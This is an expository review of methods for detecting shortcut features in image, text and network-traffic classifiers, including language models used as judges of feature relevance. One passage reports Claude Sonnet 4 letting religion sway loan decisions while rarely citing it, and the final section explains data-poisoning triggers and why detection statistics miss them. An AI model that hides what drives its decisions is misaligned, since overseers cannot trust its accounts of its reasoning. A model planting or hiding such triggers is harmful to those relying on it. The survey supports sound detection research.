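Annotators accepted only 11% of GPT-4o's 1,717 explanations. They were judging whether a cue explained a mistake, and a mistake can have other causes, such as an ambiguous question, so GPT-4o did not necessarily misjudge the relevance of the other 89% of cues. But a developer who treated every explanation as a shortcut would mostly have investigated cues that the annotators did not consider shortcuts. Nobody reviewed the 9,508 mistakes that GPT-4o did not attribute to a cue, so the number of shortcuts it missed is unknown.

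For each of the remaining 194 cases, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. One cue was an umbrella, which can lead a model to call the weather rainy even when the sun is visible. They kept a case if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max. With so few images, some cases could have passed by luck. If a cue had no effect and a model was right half the time, a drop that large would still occur about 13% of the time, and each case had three chances to pass, one with each model.

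It is also debatable whether some of the 124 are spurious correlations. In one, a model mistakes a mannequin for a person because the two look alike. Human shape is surely relevant to recognising a person, and the model may just have failed to detect the details that distinguish the two.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses classifiers that predict a person's profession from a short biography. In one training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked at texts that strongly activated a feature inside the language model that the classifier was built on, and rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to gender and to profession. The researchers could then delete influential features that Claude rated as unrelated to profession.

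They compared Claude's ratings with 60 that they had made by hand, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Two judges who agree on 80% of cases when chance would give 60% have a κ of 0.5. Claude's κ was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, which is moderate agreement. These figures may be too high because the researchers had adjusted the prompt after looking at cases where the ratings differed. Claude typically erred by giving a 0 to a related feature. If that feature concerns profession, the method deletes a feature the classifier should use.

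People had made the same kind of judgement in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), marking 55 of 67 internal features as irrelevant to profession. Deleting those features worked as well as deleting 55 features chosen with the help of gender labels. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) selects features by a statistical score rather than a language-model judge, to avoid the judge's cost and possible biases.

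Other comparisons measure only the accuracy of the corrected model. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) reports that removing the attributes its automatic method identified worked as well as removing those people identified, or better. That result is useful to a developer, but two quite different lists of attributes could produce similar accuracy. None of these experiments has the model judge the same feature for two different purposes, and none requires domain knowledge like a radiologist's. They also use models from 2024 or earlier as judges, so the newest models may do better.

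### Recognising a hydrant without its street

Whether a model's predictions follow such verdicts is easier to test, because researchers can measure accuracy with a cue present and absent. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, did this for models that take both images and text:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with a target object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. Further questions to GPT-4 remove unsuitable suggestions, including parts of the target itself, such as the screen of a laptop.
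2. An object detector scores a large set of images for each remaining cue.
3. The model under test sees the 50 or 100 images with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest. It answers three differently worded questions about whether the target is there.
4. The difference between the two sets in the share of "yes" answers is the gap for that cue. The system keeps the cue with the largest gap.

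The researchers ran the procedure on images with the target and on images without it. The table gives the average share of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

| Model | Target present, strong cue | Target present, weak cue | Target absent, strong cue | Target absent, weak cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
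| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The cue helped when the target was present, because "yes" was then the correct answer, and hurt when the target was absent. Llama-3.2, for example, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. Qwen3.5, released in 2026, had the smallest gaps in this table, but on a set of 100 ImageNet classes its gaps were larger than those of the older Qwen2-VL.

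Choosing the largest of many gaps inflates the averages somewhat, although Hosseini and colleagues report larger gaps than a random baseline would produce. Ravuru and Srivastava raise the more serious objection that SpurLens compares different photographs and therefore measures a correlation, not the effect of the cue. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or partly hidden. The false reports are harder to explain this way because those photographs contain no hydrant, but a street scene can still contain other things that look like one.

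In another test, the researchers deleted the parts of each COCO image that showed the target, then gave Qwen2-VL the rest. The model still reported the target in 35.3% of images with a strong cue and 15.1% of those with a weak one. Images with missing pieces are unlike ordinary photographs, which may have raised both figures. When the images were completely black, the model answered "yes" 5.5% of the time.

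### Telling a model about the cue

A model might rely on a cue such as a street only because nobody has told it to be careful. Hosseini and colleagues tested this by naming the strongest cue in the prompt. For Qwen2-VL, the gap in false reports fell from 8.3 to 4.0 percentage points, but the gap in recognising targets that were present rose from 6.2 to 8.1. Llama-3.2 and LLaVA-v1.6 changed less. The team concludes that prompting can't remove the reliance. That seems right, though prompting can reduce one kind of error, as it did for Qwen2-VL.

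In SpurLens, GPT-4 proposes the cues and other models look at the images, so it doesn't test whether a single model contradicts itself. Yang and colleagues come closer to such a test, because GPT-4o made the original mistakes and then named the cues when asked to explain them. The team later prompted it to describe potentially spurious features before answering and then not to rely on them.

| Questions | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, prompt about spurious features |
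|---|---|---|
| Original mistakes | 16.1% | 41.9% |
| Generated images with the cue | 42.9% | 58.1% |
| Ordinary questions | 80.5% | 78.6% |

The large gain in the first row may not show that the prompt helped, because the researchers had selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong. Almost any change to its answers would have raised the score, and random guessing would score 40.7%. The generated images are a fairer test. On those, the prompt raised GPT-4o's score by about 15 points but left it about 20 points below its score on ordinary questions.

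Further training had a larger effect. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images with some of the cues raised its accuracy on original questions with other cues from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its performance on ordinary questions dropped by 14%, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that some of models' usual accuracy comes from shortcuts.

Models can also rely on a cue without mentioning it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on job candidates, loans and university applications, and explain their reasoning. A language model suggested details that might matter and rewrote each application with a detail added or removed. A detail counted as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions significantly and the deciding model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

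Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they mentioned a minority religion, a net difference of about 92 out of 2,500. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one case, it called the applicant's debts too high in one application and acceptable in an otherwise identical one. The effects are small, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero for a third of the influences.

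Some of these biases may not be spurious. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, which may be what an employer with Spanish-speaking customers wants. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift and leave open whether it is inappropriate.

The study doesn't detect when a model relies on a cue after calling it irrelevant. If a model dismissed religion as "not a factor", the researchers counted that as mentioning it. A direct test would be to ask the model whether religion is relevant, then change the applicant's religion and see whether the decision changes. The researchers could probably answer part of this question from their data, since some of the responses they filtered out may contain such dismissals.

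Even an unrelated image can affect a model's answer. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gave 13 models questions with images taken from other questions. Accuracy fell below what the models had reached with no image, by 2.9 points for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and by more for larger ones. A person might also assume that a picture supplied with a question is related to it, so this result is better evidence of how the models predict than of what they know.

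### Why a correct verdict need not govern a prediction

A model that answers "Is a street part of a hydrant?" can draw on text about streets and hydrants. To answer "Is there a hydrant in this picture?", it also has to interpret the picture, and the two answers need not rely on the same information. Training on images and captions rewards each correct answer separately and doesn't penalize predictions that conflict with what the model would say about which features are relevant.

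The street can also be useful evidence. Suppose that 20% of street pictures and 1% of warehouse pictures contain a hydrant, and that a blurry red shape is ten times as likely to appear if there is a hydrant as if there isn't. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a hydrant = (share with a hydrant / share without) × 10

In the street, the odds are (0.20 / 0.80) × 10 = 2.5, a probability of 71%. In the warehouse, they are about 0.1, or 9%. A model that answers "yes" in the street and "no" in the warehouse is making the best guess in both places, though it will miss every blurry hydrant in a warehouse. The same model can correctly state that a hydrant is still a hydrant wherever it stands, because that is a fact about what hydrants are, while the 71% concerns how often they appear.

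Part of the problem may arise in the vision encoder, a network that models of this kind typically use to turn the image into numbers for the language model. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the encoder's output and found an average gap of about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's. If the encoder represents a hydrant less distinctly when there is no street around it, the language model's knowledge can't restore the missing detail.

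For these reasons, it is risky to infer from a model's good answers that it has the kind of knowledge that matters here. The philosophical paper *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) criticises automatically crediting language models with knowledge because they perform well. A well-known image model performed well on pictures of horses by detecting a watermark.

The gap matters less when one model judges the features and another does the classifying. In UNMASK, GPT-4o sorts features for BERT, so it only has to judge them correctly, even if it would rely on the same spurious features as a classifier. The gap matters a great deal to anyone hoping that a knowledgeable model will avoid shortcuts in its own predictions.

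### Biased judges and shared errors

A language model used only as a judge can also rate an answer higher for its length or style, and the data that developers use to check the judge may have the same bias. Ravuru and Srivastava found that in one part of RewardBench2, where the design should have made labels neutral, length still predicted which answers were labelled as preferred. In the part on factual accuracy, the strongest patterns involved formatted headings.

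It is unclear how far this affects verdicts on features. A judge that favours polished explanations might accept a far-fetched reason for keeping a feature because it is well written. Testers could check by describing the same feature once briefly and once at length, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a way to build such tests. Language models rewrite answers to introduce one of seven biases, and two human experts check whether the bias is present and whether the better answer is still better. The experts agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the language models' output. People are not a perfect standard, and some disagreement between them and automatic judges is unavoidable. This is a weaker defence of automatic judges when a fact settles the question, such as whether hospitals send asthmatics to intensive care.

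Errors that the judge shares with the model it judges are harder to detect. If GPT-4o treats a misleading umbrella as relevant, it may give the wrong answer and then also fail to identify the umbrella as the cause. Ravuru and Srivastava reduce this risk by using models from different developers to write and check the counterfactual edits. How much that helps depends on how different the models are. Two judges that each overlook 20% of spurious features independently will both overlook only 4%, but if they learned the same misconceptions from the same websites, they could both overlook the full 20%. Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-4 and other language models propose largely the same cues. They take this agreement as evidence of reliability, but the models could also be omitting the same cues.

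Interventions like the edits in UNMASK are a better way to catch a judge's errors about what a classifier relies on, but they can't show that the judge is wrong about what the classifier should rely on.

None of these remedies supplies knowledge that nobody has written down. When Wulczyn and colleagues found tumour cells next to fat, the published literature contained several explanations but hadn't settled on one, so even two independent judges that had read all of it would have had to guess. A hospital's habits may never appear in print. Developers can put such information in a prompt if they have it, but then the crucial fact comes from a person rather than the model.

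### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A fair test would use features that no model could have read about. Testers could collect new data in several specialist fields and keep the results private. In a plant nursery, for example, they might find that plants in dark pots are more often diseased. Dark pots could warm the roots and make plants vulnerable, or a gardener might have moved sick plants into them. The testers would find out which by assigning healthy plants to dark and light pots at random and comparing how many in each group became diseased.

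They would then ask for a verdict on each feature under two stated purposes. If dark pots do cause disease, their colour is relevant to a model that predicts which plants in the nursery will fall ill next month, but spurious for a model that should identify a disease from the leaves alone. With 200 features whose correct verdict changes with the purpose, a judge that ignored the purpose would get exactly half of the 400 verdicts right.

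Language models, specialists and people without special knowledge should all receive the same descriptions. Some questions should hide the feature names, so that testers can see how much the judges infer from the names and how much from the statistics. The results should list relevant features judged spurious separately from spurious features judged relevant, because removing a relevant feature does different damage from keeping a spurious one.

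If language models did as well as the specialists, the claim that only people have the necessary knowledge would no longer hold, at least in the fields tested. If they matched only the people without special knowledge, developers could use them to judge features such as lakes and umbrellas but would still need a doctor to judge features in X-rays. The testers could then have the same models diagnose the plants from photographs in which only the colour of the pot had been changed. If a model had called the colour spurious for that task and then changed its diagnosis, it would clearly have contradicted itself, which no existing study has clearly shown.

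## What automated shortcut detection can and cannot do

Even a language model that judged every feature correctly would do only part of the work of finding a shortcut. It needs features to judge, and a spurious feature does harm only if the classifier relies on it. The work has five steps:

1. Propose candidate features.
2. Test whether each candidate correlates with the label.
3. Test whether the model relies on it.
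4. Give the verdict.
5. Decide what to do.

Algorithms can propose thousands of candidate shortcuts, but each is usually a group of pictures or a direction inside a network, and a person or a language model has to recognise what it represents. Testing whether a candidate correlates with the label needs no outside knowledge once there is a way to measure it. Software can also test by itself whether a model relies on a feature, if it can change that feature without changing the correct label. That is easy for the colour of a digit but hard for a sentence, where someone has to check the edits.

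Judging whether a feature is spurious or relevant requires outside knowledge. In the last step, a program can delete a feature or retrain a model, but someone has to decide whether keeping the feature is riskier than losing it. Existing methods automate different steps and bring in that judgement at different points.

### Clustering heatmaps

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an older type of image classifier that recognised horses well. Its heatmaps for some horse pictures highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier became much less confident that the picture showed a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph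 of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse".

To make a heatmap, their software takes the classifier's score f(x) for a picture x and passes it back through the model layer by layer. It divides the score among the units according to their contributions until every pixel p has a share Rₚ, and the shares add up to the score:

Σ Rₚ = f(x)

Checking thousands of heatmaps one by one is slow, so the team developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to group similar ones. SpRAy compares the heatmaps in pairs. One possible measure of similarity, which the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes, is

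sᵢⱼ = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

where hᵢ and hⱼ are two heatmaps and σ sets how quickly the similarity falls as they differ. Identical heatmaps score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. SpRAy then looks for clusters whose members resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four clusters. In one, the classifier responded to the horse and rider. In two others, it responded to the source tag, with one cluster for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. In the last, it responded to hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. SpRAy produced the clusters automatically, but a person had to look at them and judge that the tag was spurious.

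SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes in the dataset. A second classifier accepted only square pictures, so software had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the classifier had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting each heatmap as a point on a two-dimensional map for people to inspect. The 2026 reproducibility study used SpRAy to label groups when data were scarce and nearly every example fitted the shortcut, and found that SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. This limitation is serious because a handful of exceptions may be too few to form their own cluster.

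### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

The source tag was easy to recognise once someone had seen it in the heatmaps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations of this kind help people who don't know what to look for. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. To confirm that a model trained on these pictures relied on the added signal, they calculated

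score = P( answer is class j with the signal | answer is not class j without it )

where j is the class that had the signal in training. They counted a model as relying on the signal if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The team then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw heatmaps, some how strongly the classifier responded to particular concepts, some the training pictures that had most influenced it, and some only its answers. The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals.

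None of the explanations helped uninformed participants detect that a model relied on a spurious signal. Even among participants who had been warned, only the concept method helped, and only for visible signals. That method requires the user to name a concept before testing it, so it can only check signals the user already suspects. Heatmaps could raise false alarms by highlighting a signal that the model did not rely on.

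*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this result is, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. Both papers could be right, because an explanation can contain a clue that people overlook. The discovery of the blue padding fits this possibility, since the heatmaps contained the information but the researchers noticed it only after software had sorted them. Adebayo and colleagues did not test clustered heatmaps, so their study doesn't show whether clustering would have helped the participants.

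### Photographs without the object

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, made the judgement easier by narrowing the question. They call a spurious feature *harmful* if it is enough to make a classifier predict a class when no object of that class is present. For example, a bird feeder is harmful if the classifier predicts "hummingbird" for a picture of a feeder with no bird.

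To find such features in ImageNet, they split a network's score for class k into components:

scoreₖ(x) = Σ αₗ(x) + constant, summed over the components l

Each component describes one way the class's training pictures vary. For example, one of the hummingbird components responds to red feeders. For each component, software starts from a plain grey image and changes it to maximize αₗ. If the resulting image shows a feeder without a bird and the network still confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the component is a strong candidate.

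Software selected ten components per class, and a machine-learning researcher looked at the generated image, five training photographs and their heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if all of these pointed to something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person had checked the results, 322 features in 233 classes remained. (The *Salient ImageNet* project found 630 with a looser criterion, although it also used a different network.)

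The team then collected real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. Four networks classified feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. The team published 75 such photographs for each of 100 of the features, as a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. They kept only photographs that at least two of the four networks had misclassified, so the dataset is useful for comparing models but not for measuring how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

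On this dataset, the researchers measured how often a network assigns the class a higher probability in a real example than in a photograph with only the feature. A network trained to resist adversarial examples scored 0.630, where 1 is perfect. Subtracting the positive contributions of the marked components raised the score to 0.763 and lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some large models trained on more data scored above 0.9 without correction, but none was free of the problem.

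One test for a shortcut is to show a network images that contain a feature but not the object, such as feeders without hummingbirds, and check whether it still reports the object. Judging whether a photograph contains a hummingbird is much easier than judging whether a feeder is relevant to recognising one. But the test finds only false alarms. If a network detects collapsed lungs by the chest tube, X-rays of patients who still have the tube after their lung has recovered would expose the mistake. They would not reveal that the network also misses untreated patients, who have no tube.

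### Varying how much a model knows about age

Some features are partly relevant. A patient's age affects the risk of many diseases, but a model may rely on age too heavily and miss a disease in patients whose age is unusual for it. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a shortcut as an effect of an attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The user decides what counts as a considerable improvement.

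Their method, ShorT, gives the model a second output, which predicts the patient's age. During training, the team multiplied the learning signal from this output by a chosen number. A positive number trains the network to store information about age, and a negative one trains it to discard that information. The team trained 125 models with 25 different settings. They checked whether the models that encoded more information about age were also less fair, meaning that their rates of correct detections and false alarms varied more with age.

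| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and unfairness | Shortcut detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | 0.22 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs, data with a larger age difference | Age | 0.67 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs, data balanced by age | Age | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | No |

A positive number in the table means that more encoding went with more unfairness. (The paper measures encoding of age by the error in predicting it, which reverses the sign.)

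The acne result shows why a strong correlation in the data isn't enough to diagnose a shortcut. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions, and the model was worse at recognising acne in older patients, but changing how much it encoded age did not significantly affect this gap. Brown and colleagues suggest that the condition may look different in some groups, or that the labels may be less accurate. The evidence against a shortcut is not strong, however, because the correlation of 0.18 only narrowly missed statistical significance, and the 0.22 in the original lung data only narrowly reached it.

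Measuring only how much a model encodes an attribute would also be misleading. Among models that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on the balanced data and by 47% for those trained on the data with the larger age difference.

ShorT can automatically test whether a model relies on an attribute, but only if someone has already named and recorded that attribute. People also have to choose the measure of fairness and decide how much extra accuracy would justify using the attribute. Brown and colleagues recommend consulting medical experts and patient groups about these choices. They treat age as possibly causing disease but race as a social category whose use is probably a shortcut, and that distinction depends on knowledge from outside the X-rays.

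### Deleting features inside a language model

SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, doesn't require anyone to name the attribute first. Its main test used the same kind of biographies that Karvonen and colleagues used, with only male professors and female nurses in the training data. No statistical test on those data could have determined whether the developers meant the classifier to predict profession or gender.

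The classifier used the internal activity of a small language model. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites such activity as a combination of a few recognisable features, gives

x = Σ fᵢ vᵢ + b + error

Here x is the activity at one point in the model, vᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, fᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Software then estimates how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero, and selects the features with the largest effects. A person reads texts that activate these features and marks the features unrelated to profession, which software then deletes.

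| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy on the worst group | How well it predicts gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| After deleting the marked features | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| After deleting them and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

The figures come from test data in which gender and profession were unrelated, so the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time. After retraining, the person's judgements almost made up for the lack of balanced data. But the autoencoder missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activity, and nobody can inspect any feature in the part it missed.

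Later work has tried to automate the human's judgement. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model filter the features, and found that an autoencoder's scores before and after this filtering correlated at 0.81. But they had first ranked the features by their effect on the unwanted attribute, so the selection did not depend on the language model's judgement alone. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which applies SHIFT to autoencoders trained on specialised topics, also replaces human judgement with a measured effect on gender predictions. This works only after someone has decided that gender is the spurious attribute and provided labels for it.

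### Features that common sense cannot judge

Most adults can judge whether a source tag or a bird feeder is a spurious feature, but few can judge a TCP window size. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that identify apps, malware or types of activity from encrypted network traffic. Because encryption hides the content, these classifiers have to rely largely on technical fields such as addresses, timings and packet sizes.

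Their system, BiasSeeker, extracts these fields from 19 public datasets and ranks them by adjusted mutual information with the label:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

I is the mutual information between a field X and the label Y, E[I] is the amount expected by chance, and H is the uncertainty about X or Y alone. The result is close to 0 for an uninformative field and at most 1. People who understand networks then sort the top fields into three categories: identifiers that may reveal the label, values that depend on the particular computer or session, and technical details unrelated to the task.

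The window size, the amount of data a computer will accept at once, is in the last category. The researchers compared traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. The difference between the two distributions was 2.36 for the window size and 0.06 for packet length, on a scale where 0 means identical. An algorithm could find that instability without any knowledge of networks. But the checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors, varied less between environments, and Wang and colleagues reject it because they know what it is for.

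Whether a feature is spurious or relevant can also depend on the task. The server name, which encrypted connections often reveal, is a sensible clue for identifying an app, but it is less reliable for detecting malware because malware writers can change it to avoid detection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to make the final decision, but BiasSeeker cuts the fields to inspect from hundreds to a short list.

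That list may be incomplete. A field can carry only a little information about the label and rank far down, and two fields may be informative only in combination, like the verb and the adjective in Eisenstein's reviews. The researchers argue that a shortcut should appear near the top of the ranking because it must carry some information about the label, but that argument does not cover these cases.

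### Where the verdict enters

The table also includes ShortcutProbe, the method by Zheng and colleagues that looks for features shared by classes a model confuses.

| Method | Candidate features | Correlation test | Reliance test | Where the verdict enters | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy (Lapuschkin and colleagues) | Clusters of heatmaps | None | Heatmaps, then edited pictures | A person inspects the clusters | The developer decides |
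| Harmful features (Neuhaus and colleagues) | Components of the class score | None | Photographs with the feature but not the object | A person marks components that show something else | Software subtracts them from the score |
| ShorT (Brown and colleagues) | Attributes named by a person | Comparison of the attribute across labels | Models that encode the attribute to different degrees | People choose the attribute, the fairness measure and the acceptable trade-off | The developer picks a fairer model or rebalances the data |
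| SHIFT (*Sparse Feature Circuits*) | Influential features inside the model | None | Estimated effect of setting each to zero | A person marks irrelevant features | Software deletes them |
| BiasSeeker (Wang and colleagues) | Fields in network traffic | Adjusted mutual information | Accuracy with the field hidden or changed | People with domain knowledge sort the top fields | The developer removes or converts them |
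| ShortcutProbe (Zheng and colleagues) | Features shared by confused classes | None | Whether the feature alone produces the same answer | A general rule treats all such features as spurious | Software retrains the last layer |

ShortcutProbe is the only method in the table that doesn't need a person to judge individual features, because its designers adopted one rule for all features. With SpRAy and the autoencoder of Müller and colleagues, a person makes that judgement, while UNMASK gets it mainly from a language model at the start.

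If people judge whether a feature is spurious before testing whether the model relies on it, as in ShorT, the method can investigate only features that someone already suspects. If they judge after the test, as in SHIFT, they can discover unsuspected features and need to judge only those that affect the model. But they can't judge a feature if they don't recognise what the software shows them.

### The cost of a wrong verdict

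If a detector classifies a spurious feature as relevant, the shortcut stays in the model, which may then fail in use, as the pneumonia networks did on X-rays from other hospitals. If it classifies a relevant feature as spurious, removing the feature discards useful information. For example, breast cancer is much more common in women, so a model that could not use a patient's sex might become less accurate.

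Suppose that p is the probability that a feature is spurious, M is the harm from keeping it if it is, and R is the harm from removing it if it is relevant. Removing the feature has the lower expected cost if

p · M > (1 − p) · R, or equivalently p > R / (M + R)

If keeping a spurious feature would do nine times as much harm as removing a relevant one, developers should remove a feature when the chance that it is spurious is above 10%. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold rises to 50%. An algorithm can do this calculation, but it can't learn from the training data how harmful each mistake would be, because that depends on how people will use the model.

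Developers usually notice the drop in accuracy from removing a feature before they notice any harm from keeping it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the addresses and port numbers in their data with random values, one classifier's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.2% on a VPN dataset and from 39.1% to 25.5% on a ransomware dataset. The test data came from the same collections as the training data, so addresses would have predicted the labels there too. Removing either a shortcut or a relevant feature would lower accuracy in such a test. The harm from keeping the addresses would appear only later, on a network with different addresses.

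The article also reports that removing server names consistently lowered accuracy, but its figures include several increases, such as from 96.2% to 97.8% on another VPN dataset. An increase doesn't prove that a feature is spurious either, since removing it could have reduced noise or changed the result by chance.

Developers have options besides keeping or deleting a feature. Wang and colleagues convert some absolute values into differences between successive packets. A sequence number's starting value depends on the session, but the difference between successive numbers shows how much data a packet contained. ShorT produces models that use an attribute, such as age, to different degrees. For detecting an enlarged heart, some of these models were fairer than the original and just as accurate. For detecting fluid around the lungs, models that encoded age less also performed worse.

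A correction may also be too broad. One method in the 2026 reproducibility study removes a feature from the model's internal representation of every picture. Removing water this way might help the model distinguish ducks from pigeons, but it would be a bad idea if the model also had to recognise lakes.

### Why planted shortcuts cannot test the verdict

Researchers often test detection and correction methods on datasets in which they have planted a shortcut. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) contains about 152,000 generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of location. In one training set, 97% of the bulldogs are in a desert and the rest are on a beach, while in the test set all the bulldogs are on dirt. With a standard network, none of the correction methods the team tried exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest version of the dataset.

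Such a dataset is a good test of whether a method can find a background the model relies on, and whether a correction works, because the designers control the correlation and know exactly which pictures break it. But they decided before generating any pictures that the breed was relevant and the location spurious. A different task would reverse this, as with the birds and their habitats.

A detector that rejected every background would therefore be right on both Spawrious and Waterbirds. It would make mistakes on tasks where the background matters, such as recognising a stop sign from a car, but neither dataset would expose those mistakes. Adding more planted backgrounds would not help. The test would need features that are spurious for one purpose but relevant for another, like the colour of the nursery's pots, and features that look incidental but matter, like the fat next to the bowel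 tumours.

Tests with planted shortcuts can still identify a system that judges relevance very badly. If a system classifies an artificial hospital tag as relevant to the age of a hand's bones, nobody should trust it with harder cases. Passing such a test would show only that its answers match the designers' on features they chose because the answer was obvious.

### Triggers that somebody planted on purpose

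Some attackers plant spurious correlations in training data to control a model, which is a form of data poisoning. For instance, an attacker might add a small yellow square to some pictures and label all of them "cat". A model trained on these data may classify any picture with the square as a cat. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts such manipulations as a deliberate source of spurious correlations.

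Whether software can find the trigger depends on the statistic it uses. Suppose 50 of 100,000 pictures have the square and there are ten equally common classes. The adjusted mutual information between the square and the label would be only about 0.0005, because the square gives no information about the labels of the other 99,950 pictures. BiasSeeker would probably rank the square near the bottom. The test that Gardner and colleagues used for words would give a z of about 21, far above their threshold, because it uses only the pictures with the square.

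Both calculations require somebody to have thought of yellow squares as a candidate feature. An attacker can choose a pattern that nobody is likely to propose, and ordinary test pictures won't contain it. Adebayo and colleagues studied a similar situation, in which the person checking a model has only inputs without the spurious signal. They found that the explanations could not conclusively show that the model relied on that signal.

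Finding a trigger does not show whether an attacker planted it, even if the trigger is a yellow square that has nothing to do with cats, because developers also plant patterns for legitimate reasons. A model's owner can train it to respond unusually to a secret pattern, as a watermark that helps to prove ownership if someone steals the model. An attacker's trigger and an owner's watermark could be the same yellow square and produce the same behaviour. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to find out who put the square there and why.
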